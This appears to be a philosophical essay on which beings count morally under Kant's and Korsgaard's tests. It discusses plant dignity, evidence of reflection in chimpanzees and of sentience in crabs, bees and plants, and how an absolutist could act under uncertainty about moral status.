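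Taylor claims that these beliefs support an attitude of respect and make it appropriate, not that they entail it. They may well lead many people to adopt it. But a wheat farmer could accept all of the ecology and still regard wheat as food, and it is hard to see what mistake he would be making.

### Sailors, a cat and a world without minds

In *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster tried to put the burden of proof on those who think only sentient beings count morally. Animals presumably evolved the capacity for pleasure and pain because it helped them stay alive. He therefore found it arbitrary to give moral standing to beings that have this capacity and deny it to beings that stay alive without it. But why a capacity evolved doesn't determine why it matters. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, and it doesn't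 follow that the genes matter more than the love.

Gary Varner gives a better argument in "Biocentric Individualism", an essay in the anthology *The Ethics of the Environment*. He thinks a person's interests include more than what she wants, or would want if she were well informed and gave equal weight to every stage of her life, though many philosophers equate the two. Nineteenth-century British sailors needed about 10 milligrams of ascorbic acid a day to avoid scurvy. They had never heard of ascorbic acid and could not have learned about it from the best science of the time, but getting enough of it was surely in their interests.

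One could reply that the sailors would have wanted it if they had known everything science would ever discover. So Varner adds the example of his cat, Nanci, who likes going outside, where she might catch feline leukaemia. Nanci could never understand this risk, and it makes little sense to ask what she would want if she did. Staying indoors still seems to be in her interests in at least one way. Varner concludes that biological needs create interests regardless of desires. Plants have biological needs, so they have interests too.

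Varner is right that we can have interests we know nothing about. But scurvy makes a sailor's gums bleed and his joints ache, and leukaemia would make Nanci miserable. We can explain why their needs matter by pointing to what they experience if nobody meets those needs. We can't explain a geranium's need for water in this way. The examples therefore show that a conscious being's good can extend beyond its desires, but they don't show that a being without consciousness has a good that matters.

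Varner's second argument adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who asked whether a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one if nobody ever saw either. Varner asks us to choose between a lifeless world and one full of plants and other living things, none of which will ever be conscious or meet anything that is. If we think creating the living world would be better, he says, we seem to believe that even unconscious life has value.

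Varner himself doubted that this would persuade anyone who wasn't already nearly convinced. Even someone who prefers the living world need not agree that plants have moral standing. Moore's beautiful world contained mountains and sunsets, and we can think sunsets make a world better without thinking that anyone can wrong a sunset.

### A car, a weed and a dog

Korsgaard explains why she excludes plants from the beings that count morally by comparing a car, the weeds in her garden and an animal, such as a dog. All three can function well or badly. What is good for the car depends on people's purposes, but rain is good for the weeds even though the gardener would rather they died. Korsgaard agrees with Taylor on this point, and she excludes the car for much the same reason that he excludes the missile.

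The good of the weeds is functional. Korsgaard explains in *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace* that something is functionally good for a thing if it helps the thing perform its function, and that an organism's function is to survive and reproduce. Water is functionally good for a dog too. But a thirsty dog also wants the water and goes to look for it, so the water is good from the dog's own point of view, which makes it part of the dog's final good. Korsgaard thinks final goods came into the world with animals, because animals function partly by pursuing what is good for them.

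Korsgaard ties this sense of "good for" to a being's evaluative attitudes, such as desires, pains, fears and loves. Some of these attitudes are directed at things other than experiences. For example, a dog that wants its owner to come home wants the owner, not a pleasant feeling. But on her account, nothing can be good in this sense for a being with no evaluative attitudes.

We can test this line with a variation on Korsgaard's question about torture. Suppose you are about to permanently lose consciousness, but your body will go on digesting food and healing its wounds. Would it matter, for your sake, whether someone kept your body going for another forty years? Many people would say no, or would care only as they care about their corpse. If so, they don't value their own functioning once they can no longer experience anything. Korsgaard's argument that animals are ends in themselves starts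 from what we claim for ourselves when we pursue our own good, so people who give this answer are not starting from a claim about anything they share with a weed.

Someone who believes that a living human body is sacred will answer differently, so the test won't convince everyone. But it gives a reason for treating a dog differently from a weed, beyond finding dogs more appealing.

### Bacteria, fungi and sponges

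The line is harder to defend if what matters is *pursuing* a good. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) observes that Korsgaard's official criterion is agency, with sentience as a condition on the relevant kind of agency. He argues that agency is found in much simpler organisms than sentience is. Single cells detect their surroundings and respond in ways that serve their own good. Bacteria swim towards sugar, for example, and fungi grow towards food.

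Some plants respond to sound surprisingly fast. Godfrey-Smith describes a 2019 study in which researchers played the sound of a flying bee to evening primroses. Within three minutes, the flowers produced sweeter nectar, which probably makes cross-pollination more likely. They also responded to artificial sounds at similar frequencies but not to higher-pitched ones.

Korsgaard defines an animal as an organism that functions at least partly by representing its surroundings through its senses and acting on those representations. A sponge is an animal to a biologist, but it has no nervous system and does very little, so it may not be one in her sense. The primrose might come closer to meeting her definition. Korsgaard allows that the difference between a plant's responses and an animal's actions might be one of degree. Plants would then be "in a very elementary sense, agents", and might have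 a final good.

Godfrey-Smith thinks this concession is right about agency. The primrose seeks its own good by tracking its surroundings, and he doesn't accept that seeking a good through feelings makes it a different kind of good. He makes a similar criticism of Nussbaum, who bases justice for animals on their "significant striving" but restricts it to sentient animals. She contrasts creatures that feel attracted to what is good for them with creatures that move mechanically, and he points out that many organisms fit neither description. In earlier lectures, when the kind of agency she cared about seemed to extend to too many organisms, she simply added sentience as a requirement and credited the utilitarians with the idea.

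Korsgaard can still separate the dog from the weed if she drops the claim that seeking a good is enough for moral standing and relies on the dog's point of view. Bacteria, fungi and sponges then pose no special problem. Like the weed, they lack standing unless they turn out to feel something, which is an empirical question. But agency then plays little part in deciding which beings have standing. Korsgaard seems willing to accept this, since she writes that she ends up "agreeing with the utilitarians about which creatures have moral standing".

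Godfrey-Smith also limits moral concern to sentient beings. He thinks we discover which beings are sentient but *decide* where moral concern ends, and that we can make this decision more or less reasonably. In his view, we developed our respect for agency in dealing with one another, and a primrose's agency is so unlike ours that extending this respect to it is possible but not well motivated. He admits that we don't have to accept this conclusion, and that it is not very systematic to value agency so much in people and not at all in plants. Kant was looking for a principle that binds every rational being, so a Kantian could hardly leave the boundary to such a decision.

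### The Swiss committee on plants

The duty in the Swiss constitution to respect the "dignity of the creature" covers plants as well as animals. The Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology (ECNH), which advises the government, had to work out what this could mean, and published its opinion in April 2008 as *The dignity of living beings with regard to plants*.

The members first compared their intuitions about examples and agreed only that we should not harm or destroy plants arbitrarily. Their example was a farmer who mows grass for his animals and then, on his way home, cuts the heads off flowers with his scythe for no reason. They then worked through the theoretical options in order. The opinion reports majorities and minorities but not the number of votes.

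| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Which organisms count for their own sake? | All living ones (clear majority) | Only those with reason, or only sentient ones (a small minority each) |
| Can we harm an organism that experiences nothing? | Yes (clear majority) | No |
| Do individual plants have inherent worth? | Yes (clear majority) | No |
| Does a plant species count for its own sake? | No (slight majority) | Yes |
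| Do plant communities, such as meadows, have inherent worth? | No (clear majority) | Yes |
| May owners treat their plants entirely as they please? | No | Yes |

Most of the committee therefore agreed with Taylor about which beings count, but not that they count equally. A majority thought we need weaker reasons to use a plant than to use a vertebrate. A majority also held that treating plants purely as instruments requires moral justification. A slight majority thought some uses might even be absolutely prohibited, such as those that destroy plants' ability to reproduce and adapt.

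In practice, the opinion permits most of what people already do to plants. The majority saw no conflict between plants' dignity and genetic modification that leaves them able to reproduce and adapt. They also approved of any action that serves human self-preservation, if it is appropriate and suitably cautious. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics complained that Swiss researchers applying for grants in plant biotechnology had to explain how they took plant dignity into account, and that the committee's guidelines only added to their confusion. Most members thought that we respect dignity by weighing interests, and even a careful researcher may not know whether she has done this correctly.

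The members agreed that the farmer's treatment of the flowers was wrong but disagreed about why. Most thought that he did something bad to the flowers. A minority thought only that his behaviour expressed a reprehensible attitude, which is very close to Kant's view. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, just before he discusses animals, Kant condemns the wanton destruction of beautiful things in nature because it weakens our disposition to love something without wanting to use it. His examples are crystals and plants, so his argument doesn't depend on the flowers being alive.

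In *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, Svoboda develops Kant's idea into a duty to ourselves not to harm any organism unnecessarily. Harm is unnecessary if its purpose is trivial, or if we could reasonably achieve the purpose with less harm. He thinks that knowingly causing such harm makes us worse people, for instance by making us arrogant. A farmer who beheads a flower for no good reason clearly violates this duty. But Svoboda has to explain why beheading a flower is arrogant when kicking a stone isn't, which is difficult if harm to the flower doesn't matter in itself.

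### Whether anyone could live by it

If every organism is an end in itself, it seems no one could get through a day without doing wrong. Varner, for example, pulls up radishes for a snack, swats mosquitoes and takes antibiotics for his sinuses. Albert Schweitzer, the Alsatian theologian and doctor who based his ethics on reverence for life, accepted that we can't avoid injuring or sacrificing life and that we become guilty whenever we do. Svoboda (2016), in *Duties Regarding Nature*, adds that parents can hardly feed their children without killing plants or animals, so on this view their duties would constantly conflict.

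The problem is especially bad for a Kantian, because nothing can be exchanged for dignity as an equivalent and Kant's ban on mere use has no exceptions. Eating an apple might be compatible with the tree's good, since animals that eat fruit help to spread the seeds. But pulling up a carrot is not compatible with the carrot's good, and it is done without the carrot's consent. If carrots had dignity in Kant's sense, we could not eat them even to avoid starving.

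Defenders of plants therefore usually allow us to rank organisms' claims. Taylor proposed priority principles for conflicts, which Svoboda says are often ad hoc. Spitler argued that Taylor's outlook makes killing wildflowers as bad as killing people. Taylor (1983), in *In Defense of Biocentrism*, replied that the outlook is reasonable. It is hard to see how he can hold that all organisms are equal and also agree with nearly everyone that killing wildflowers is less bad than killing people.

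Varner drops equality and ranks interests. He starts from cases in which satisfying one interest requires satisfying many others, but not the other way round. A successful career requires eating thousands of dinners, but a person can enjoy any one of those dinners without a career. If interests of the same type have roughly similar value, the career is generally worth more than any single dinner. Varner also holds that the death of a being that has desires is generally worse than the death of one that has none. He can therefore take antibiotics without guilt, even though they kill bacteria.

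People can live by Varner's view, but it gives the radish only a price in Kant's sense, because we may destroy it whenever something more valuable is at stake. The radish may still have some moral standing. Our inability to avoid harming plants doesn't show that they don't count, and Schweitzer himself concluded only that we should use restraint. But if we may override their standing even for a snack, it protects them from little more than pointless destruction, which the committee's minority condemned without giving plants any standing.

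## How to tell whether a being meets the test

A being counts for its own sake under Kant's test if it has reason, and under Korsgaard's if things can be good or bad from its own point of view. Nobody can observe reason or a point of view directly, so researchers have to infer them from what an animal does and how its body works.

### What would count as reason

Kant credited animals with more mental ability than his critics sometimes suppose. He allowed that an ox has a clear representation of the door of its stall. In a 1789 letter to his former student Marcus Herz, quoted in Kahn's *Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals*, Kant imagined being an animal. His representations would follow one another by association and could influence his feelings and desires, "without my being aware of them". So when an ox finds its way home, or a dog learns which cupboard holds the biscuits,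 it does nothing that Kant thought animals couldn't do.

Korsgaard draws nearly the same line between intelligence and reason, and it applies to beliefs as well as actions. An intelligent animal may learn to avoid bees, but a rational one can wonder whether all striped insects sting, and then investigate. To do this, the rational animal has to be aware that it is inclined to take one thing as evidence of another.

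Many scientists use "rational" for something much less demanding. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, mention starlings, which get the most energy for their effort by walking to food when it is very close and flying otherwise. By standards like this, even a plant or a digestive system could be rational.

Melis and Monsó call the stricter notion reflective responsiveness and take its two requirements from Korsgaard's 2018 book. An animal must identify its evidence *as* evidence and assess it in thought. A gazelle that runs away when she hears a rustle near a waterhole is also responding to evidence, but she needs to think only about the rustle and what it might mean for her safety.

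It is hard to tell from the outside whether an animal is reflecting. Melis and Monsó suggest watching how it reacts to an undermining defeater, which is a reason to give up a belief without being a reason to believe the opposite. Suppose a friend tells you that the trains are running, and you then discover that he was guessing. You have learned that your evidence was poor, not that the trains are cancelled. Responding properly seems to require thinking about your evidence.

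### Animals that know they might be wrong

Older experiments looked at whether animals know when they don't know something. In *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember*, Robert Hampton (2001) showed two monkeys a picture and, after a delay, usually let them choose whether to take a memory test. They got a peanut for picking the right picture, nothing for picking a wrong one, and a less attractive pellet for declining the test. On some trials Hampton made them take the test. Both monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on the ones they had to take, and both declined more often when he had shown them no picture.

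J. David Smith and colleagues (1995) obtained a similar result with a dolphin that had to distinguish a high tone from lower ones. It could press a third paddle to skip a trial, and it did so mostly when the tones were nearly the same.

An animal could do all this without thinking about its own mind. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that uncertainty can affect behaviour directly. A faint memory might make the test less attractive than a sure pellet. Melis and Monsó also treat Hampton's monkeys as an example of responding without reflection.

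*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, a chimpanzee chose one of two cups, and the researchers then offered it a smaller but certain reward in place of whatever was in the cup. The chimpanzees accepted the smaller reward more often when they had not been able to see where the food went. In the second, they never saw the food being hidden, and they accepted the smaller reward more often when there were more possible hiding places. These chimpanzees evidently treated a guess as riskier than something they had seen, but an animal can be sensitive to risk without examining its reasons for expecting food.

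### Taking the evidence away

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) came closer to testing for reflection. The researchers worked with chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. In the basic task, a researcher hid food in one of two places, gave a chimpanzee a clue and let it choose. The researcher then gave a clue that favoured the other place and let the chimpanzee choose again. A strong clue might be a direct view of the food and a weak one the sound of a treat in a shaken box, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

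A rational agent should change its mind only if the new clue is stronger than the old one. The chimpanzees mostly did this. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, reports experiments of this design. In both of the first two, the fifteen chimpanzees switched significantly more often when their initial evidence was weaker (p < .001; chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand times).

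This might still be unreflective, because a chimpanzee that always followed the most vivid clue would behave in the same way. The researchers therefore tested 22 chimpanzees with undermining defeaters:

- In the visual version, a chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it, or a fully transparent screen.
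- In the auditory version, a chimpanzee chose a location because something rattled there. The experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not.

The chimpanzees switched significantly more often after seeing the picture or the stone than after the transparent screen or the leaf (p < .001). Whether they had seen or heard the original clue made no detectable difference.

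Hanna Schleihauf, who led the study, told ScienceAlert that reflective responsiveness means being aware of why you hold a belief, and that this result is evidence that chimpanzees have it. Her colleague Jan Engelmann says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection.

A sceptic can explain this more simply. When the stone appears, the chimpanzee may realise that the stone made the noise and stop expecting an apple. This takes a better grasp of causes than Kant's talk of association would lead us to expect, but the chimpanzee would be thinking about stones and noises, not about the quality of its evidence. The picture of the apple is harder to explain this way, because the chimpanzee has to understand that something merely looked like food. Even so, the thought that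 it was only a picture is about the picture rather than the chimpanzee's evidence.

Melis and Monsó's case for reflection in animals also draws on earlier experiments. In one, chimpanzees chose between a large grape that looked small through a lens and a small grape that looked large. All of them managed to get the large one. They could have been following a rule to pick whichever grape looks smaller, but chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn a rule like that. In another study, vervet monkeys repeatedly heard recordings of one monkey calling to signal a rival group that wasn't there. They soon paid little attention to that monkey, even when it made a different call with a similar meaning.

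Dogs and pigs have done less well on a related test. In *Nonverbal Rationality?* (Blakey and colleagues, 2025), two-year-old children, dogs and pigs watched two people indicate where a reward was. One person was always right, and the other was right only half the time. When both people then used a new action to point out the reward, neither the children nor the animals trusted the unreliable person less. Adults did respond selectively in a companion study, *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*.

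This test is probably harder than the chimpanzees' test, because the subjects must work out over many trials that someone is unreliable. The children's failure is still a problem for anyone who wants to use such experiments to decide who is a person. If failing showed that pigs lack reason, it would show the same about toddlers. Korsgaard avoids this by treating a toddler as a rational being at an early stage of life, but she then needs more than test scores to explain why a pig is different.

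### What Korsgaard could still deny

Even if a chimpanzee can recognise that a piece of evidence is bad, Korsgaard could still deny that chimpanzees are rational, because she requires more than Melis and Monsó do. They argue that an animal can respond to a defeater (a reason to give up a belief) without thinking about its own thoughts. Korsgaard requires awareness of one's grounds *as* grounds, which she considers a form of self-consciousness because it involves identifying oneself as the subject of one's own mental states.

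She agrees that animals can be aware of themselves in other ways. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror can think something like "this is how I look", and one that knows its place in a hierarchy also has some sense of itself. But reason in her sense requires the further thought "this is how I am now disposed to act, or to think". A chimpanzee could decide that a rattle is a poor guide to apples without thinking about itself.

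Korsgaard (2009) also distinguishes following a principle from merely conforming to it. In *The Activity of Reason*, she argues that being rational means taking a requirement as an instruction, as one does when following a recipe. Someone who happens to add salt at the right moment is not following the recipe. The chimpanzees' choices likewise fitted a formal model of rational belief revision, but this does not prove that they were guiding themselves by its principles.

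The experiments are also about beliefs, whereas Kant bases moral standing on practical reason. A chimpanzee that gives up on one box still wants the apple. In Korsgaard's view, a non-rational animal can hold back from doing something only if another instinctive response is stronger, but a rational animal can hold back because she judges that she shouldn't do it. The box experiments don't test for that ability.

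Fieldhouse (2004) made a similar distinction in *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics*, two decades before the chimpanzee study. She thought animals have understanding and possibly some prudential reason, but not the full reason that moral agency requires. She still argued that we have direct duties to them, because they have ends by nature even though they don't set ends for themselves.

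Korsgaard's view risks being one that no experiment could count against. She says the question of which animals are rational is empirical, so some possible result ought to change her mind. One such result might be an animal turning down a reward it badly wanted, with no rival desire or fear to explain the refusal. But ruling out every rival desire would be very hard.

Kahn argues that anyone who denies that animals are rational has to explain away the evidence that they are, without also explaining away the evidence that humans are. He suspects that we are too charitable to ourselves and too critical of animals. Much of what people do is as unreflective as a gazelle's flight from danger, and we don't make anyone prove that she was following a principle before we treat her as a person.

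Unlike chimpanzees, people can tell us their reasons. Schleihauf says that giving and asking for reasons is what makes humans so special. Language is our best evidence of reflection, but that doesn't show that reflection requires language. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition and was not involved in the chimpanzee study, told Scientific American that the results suggest "a rather complex awareness". He is agnostic about what the chimpanzees' reflection contains, and they may think mainly in pictures.

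The experiments are good evidence that chimpanzees do more than follow associations, but only weak evidence that they govern themselves by principles. If chimpanzees did govern themselves by principles, they would be persons in Kant's sense and would have duties, yet few admirers of the experiments would blame a chimpanzee for failing to act on principle. Korsgaard allows that her distinctions may not be fine enough to capture what other animals are like, and chimpanzees may well be animals they fail to capture. This is a bigger problem for Kant, because his division has no place for a partly rational being.

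### Looking for feeling

Hardly anyone doubts that a chimpanzee can suffer, so under Korsgaard's test chimpanzees have moral standing whether or not they can reason. Her test is harder to apply to animals such as crabs and insects, which are very unlike us.

A crab's jerking away from something harmful is weak evidence that it feels pain. If you touch a hot stove, your hand starts to move before you feel any pain. Biologists call the detection of damage "nociception", and it can happen without any feeling. Researchers therefore look for markers, features that tend to accompany feeling in humans and that reflexes alone do not easily explain.

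In 2021 Jonathan Birch, the philosopher who reviewed Korsgaard's book, and four colleagues assessed the evidence on crustaceans and on octopuses and their relatives for the British government. They used eight markers:

- receptors that detect damage
- brain regions that combine information from different senses
- connections between the receptors and those regions
- responses that painkillers or anaesthetics change
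- trade-offs between avoiding harm and getting something else
- flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound
- learning that goes beyond getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it
- seeking out painkillers or anaesthetics when injured

They found strong evidence of sentience in true crabs and less evidence in most other crustaceans in the same group, partly because fewer people had studied the others.

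None of these markers is conclusive. Only human beings can tell us what they feel, so we can't check whether a marker accompanies feeling in other animals, and the connection might not hold in a very different body. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, but it will cross a harmful barrier to reach food, and does so more readily when hungry. So either an animal can make this kind of trade-off without feeling anything, or many very simple animals feel something.

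Failing to find a marker of pain is not conclusive either. Julia Groening and colleagues (2017), in *In Search of Evidence for the Experience of Pain in Honeybees*, gave injured bees a choice between plain sugar water and sugar water with morphine. The injured bees drank no more of the morphine solution than uninjured bees did. Their injuries may not have hurt, or morphine may not relieve pain in bees.

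People have misjudged even other human beings who couldn't speak for themselves. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors thought newborns' responses were mere reflexes. Birch treats this as a cautionary tale in an interview included in 80,000 Hours' *Beyond human minds*.

Birch has also suggested a way to find better markers. In human beings, conscious perception seems to make certain kinds of learning easier, such as learning that a puff of air will follow a tone when there is a gap between them. If an animal shows a cluster of such abilities, and loses them together under conditions that would prevent us from consciously perceiving a stimulus, this would be better evidence than any single ability. But it would be evidence of conscious perception, and a being might perceive things consciously without finding anything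 pleasant or unpleasant. It would then have no final good in Korsgaard's sense.

### A shocked crab and a hot feeder

Trade-offs are especially relevant to Korsgaard's test, because an animal that weighs a harm against a benefit seems to be pursuing its own good.

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. In *Pain Experience in Hermit Crabs?* (2009), Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel report giving crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left when they were in a preferred kind. A simple reflex would not usually depend on the kind of shell.

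Most of the shocked crabs stayed where they were. But when the researchers offered them a new shell, these crabs were more likely than unshocked crabs to move into it, and they approached it faster and spent less time inspecting it. So the shock had a lasting effect on how they weighed their options, though this doesn't show that it felt bad to them.

In *Motivational Trade-Offs and Modulation of Nociception in Bumblebees*, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues (2022) offered bees a choice of sugar-water feeders. Some were heated to a harmful 55°C and others were unheated, and each kind had its own colour. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the unheated ones contained plenty of sugar. The weaker the sugar water in the unheated feeders, the more the bees fed from the hot ones.

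The colours matter because the bees used them to decide where to feed. They were acting on something they had learned, so the trade-off must have involved the brain and not just the nerves in their feet. Gibbons and her colleagues conclude only that this is consistent with a capacity for pain. They are right not to claim more, because an engineer could build a robot that balanced heat against sugar in the same way.

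In a 2022 review, *Can Insects Feel Pain?*, Gibbons and several co-authors applied Birch's eight markers to insects. They found strong evidence of pain in adult flies and cockroaches and substantial evidence in bees. They found no good evidence that any insect lacked one of the markers, but in many insects nobody had looked for them. The stronger evidence for flies doesn't necessarily mean they are more likely than bees to feel pain, because scientists have studied flies' nervous systems in unusual detail.

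### Plants

Plants also detect damage. When a caterpillar bites one leaf of a thale cress, a small weed that biologists often study, a chemical signal reaches distant leaves within minutes and prompts them to produce defences. This is similar to nociception, and it is no better evidence of feeling than an animal's reflex.

Some evidence suggests that plants can learn. The mimosa folds its leaves when something disturbs it. Monica Gagliano and colleagues (2014) repeatedly dropped potted mimosas a short distance onto foam. The plants soon stopped folding their leaves, though they still did so when the researchers shook them, which suggests that they weren't just exhausted. About a month later, they still didn't fold their leaves when dropped. But getting used to a harmless stimulus is the simplest kind of learning, and Birch's list excludes it for that reason.

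Gagliano and another group of colleagues reported in 2016 that pea seedlings could learn to associate a breeze from a fan with light, which would have been a more impressive ability. When Kasey Markel (2020) repeated the experiment with more plants, he found no evidence of this learning.

Lincoln Taiz and colleagues argue in *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019) that plants have nothing resembling the complex nervous systems that consciousness seems to require. Feeling might arise without nerves, but we would need a positive reason to think it does in an oak, and neither the oak's responses to damage nor its growth towards light provides one. Even if plants differ from animals only by degree, as Korsgaard allows, that doesn't make the oak a borderline case.

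### How far scientists agree

In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which several hundred people have since signed. The declaration states that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, crustaceans, and octopuses and their relatives. It adds that it would be irresponsible to ignore that possibility when making decisions that affect an animal.

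The declaration is evidence of what many researchers think, not a new finding. A "realistic possibility" is much weaker than a probability, so someone could sign the declaration and still doubt that bees feel anything. The declaration doesn't mention plants.

In *Evaluating Animal Consciousness* (*Science*, 2025), Kristin Andrews, Birch and Sebo, who helped launch the declaration, defended markers as evidence that should make us more or less confident that an animal is conscious, not as proof. Andrews had argued in 2024 that scientists should stop asking which animals are conscious, assume that all of them are, and study how their experiences differ. This might be a fruitful way to do research, but it can't help us decide whether a sponge has moral standing, because it assumes the answer.

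Ben Diggles and colleagues argue in *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes and Aquatic Invertebrates* (2024) that the markers are far too easy to satisfy. They say that many of the experiments fail to separate pain from nociception, and that other researchers have often failed to reproduce the results. The complaint about nociception applies to any behavioural experiment, so if it were decisive, we could not conclude that a dog feels pain either. The complaint about replication is more useful, since repeating the experiments could answer it.

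The table shows how the two tests sort six beings on the present evidence.

| | Kant's test: does it have reason? | Korsgaard's test: does it have a point of view? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes |
| Infant | Not yet, unless a rational form of life is enough | Yes |
| Chimpanzee | It weighs evidence, but may not govern itself by principles | Yes |
| Crab | No good evidence | Probably, though critics dispute the evidence |
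| Bee | No good evidence | A realistic possibility |
| Oak | No | No good evidence |

### Reason without feeling

The adult human is the only being in the table that clearly has reason, and she also has feelings. Artificial systems may have reason without feelings. The best of them now reason better than most people about hard problems in mathematics and science. They can give reasons for their conclusions, find mistakes in those reasons and revise the conclusions, but we can't tell from this whether they feel anything.

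Korsgaard thinks a political state is an agent, though it has no feelings of its own, because it has a procedure for making decisions and a way of carrying them out. On this view, a state's agency does not require a collective psychology. An artificial system that governed itself by principles but felt nothing would be a person under Kant's principle. However, it would have no final good, so Korsgaard's argument for including animals would not cover it.

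In her 2004 lecture, Korsgaard briefly considered whether we might have duties even to machines. She granted that this "sounds absurd", but noted that people wince when things break and object to the abuse of precision tools for reasons beyond waste. She wondered whether this reaction might be a distant form of respect for anything that functions. If so, that respect has nothing to do with reasoning, and we would also owe it to machines that cannot reason, such as a good lathe.

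## Acting when it is uncertain whether a being is an end in itself

Suppose a company wants to breed crickets and grind them into flour. Nobody knows whether crickets feel anything, and philosophers disagree about whether feeling would make a cricket an end in itself. Someone who thinks there is an 8% chance that crickets feel anything, and a 50% chance that feeling is enough, should put the chance that a cricket is an end in itself at about 4%. These figures are illustrative, but any honest estimate will probably fall between zero and certainty.

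Even with ordinary duties, people can be unsure about the facts or about morality. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, imagines a man who can't remember whether he promised to help a friend paint her house. In a second version, he did promise, but he was in hospital on a strong painkiller and isn't sure that such a promise binds him. Tarsney thinks the same rules should govern both cases.

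A utilitarian can multiply the suffering the cricket farm would cause if crickets can suffer by the probability that they can, then compare the result with the good the flour would do. A Kantian can't easily do the same, because he thinks a cricket either has dignity or has none, and a 4% chance of dignity is not a small amount of dignity. Since he also thinks nothing is equivalent to dignity, it is unclear what 4% of its importance would be.

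### Forbidding every risk, or ignoring small ones

Kant gives a strict rule for doubtful cases in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793): "One oughtn't to venture anything that risks being wrong." His example is an inquisitor who is about to condemn a heretic to death because he believes God commands it. Kant says the inquisitor can't be certain of this, because the command reached him through documents that human beings wrote and interpreted. Condemning the heretic therefore risks a terrible wrong, and the inquisitor must not do it. Kant rejects "probabilism", the view that we may do something as long as we think it may well be right.

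In *Quod dubitas, ne feceris*, Timmermann argues that Kant meant this rule only for strict duties, and chiefly for the danger of violating someone's rights. If it covered every moral and practical question, we could never act. We would have to leave a friend to drown while we wondered whether to jump in or call the coastguard.

The restriction makes the rule more plausible in dealings between people, but it does little to make eating permissible. Killing an end in itself for food would surely violate a strict duty, and there is some minute chance that wheat is an end in itself. If every chance counts, the company may not make flour from wheat or from anything else.

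In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) calls this policy zero risk tolerance. He thinks the opposite policy, applying Kant's prohibition only when we are certain that it covers the being in front of us, is no better. We are hardly ever certain of anything, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply.

A more moderate policy ignores only very small chances. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that this has a "hefty cost". If the cricket company counts every chance below 5% as zero, it will treat a 4% chance the same as one in a million, and killing a billion crickets the same as killing one. Its decision may also depend on how it describes the risk, because the chance that "crickets are ends in themselves" may fall below the cut-off when the chance that "some of the animals we farm are ends in themselves" does not.

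### The threshold problem

Another option is to set a threshold for the risk of killing an end in itself. The company may then kill crickets for a large enough benefit if the risk is below the threshold, but not for any benefit if it is above. The obvious objection is that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Jackson and Smith (2006) raised a more serious one in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*.

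They imagine two skiers on separate slopes. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each of them only by shooting him. Your moral theory tells you to shoot someone who is doing this on purpose, but never someone who is doing it innocently, and you don't know which these skiers are. If each has an independent chance *p* of being innocent, the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

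1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*².

So *p* can be below your threshold even while 2*p* − *p*² is above it. You may then shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second, but you may not shoot both.

Now suppose that the company also farms snails, which have an independent 4% chance of being ends in themselves, and that the threshold is 5%. Farming crickets is permissible, and so is farming snails. But the chance that at least one of the two kinds consists of ends in themselves is 0.08 − 0.0016, or 7.84%, so farming both is wrong. With seventeen such kinds of animal, the chance would be just over 50%.

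Assuming independence favours the objection. Scientists look for much the same markers of feeling in crickets and snails, so if they are wrong about what the markers show in one, they are probably wrong about the other. This would lower the combined risk towards 4%, but the risk would stay above 4% unless the two doubts were really a single doubt, and we could set the threshold just below the combined risk.

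### Replies for the absolutist

A defender of thresholds could accept the result and say that farming snails becomes wrong once the company also farms crickets. Huemer finds this implausible when we consider many acts or many agents. A court that convicts only on overwhelming evidence will still, over thousands of trials, almost certainly punish somebody innocent. If the risks add up across trials, the court must either stop convicting people or require stronger proof against each new defendant than against the last. Similarly, whether I may eat a snail would depend on how many animals of uncertain moral status I had already eaten.

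Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, give a more Kantian answer. They suggest that the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. The only objection that could be made on a cricket's behalf is to the 4% risk that the company wrongs it, and adding snails to the business doesn't increase that risk, so the company may farm both.

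Huemer points out that risks can also accumulate for one individual, if somebody does several things to her that might each violate her rights. This is a problem for the reply in general, but less of a problem when the doubt is about moral standing. If a hen has a 4% chance of being an end in itself, taking her eggs a thousand times does not raise that chance, because the same doubt applies each time.

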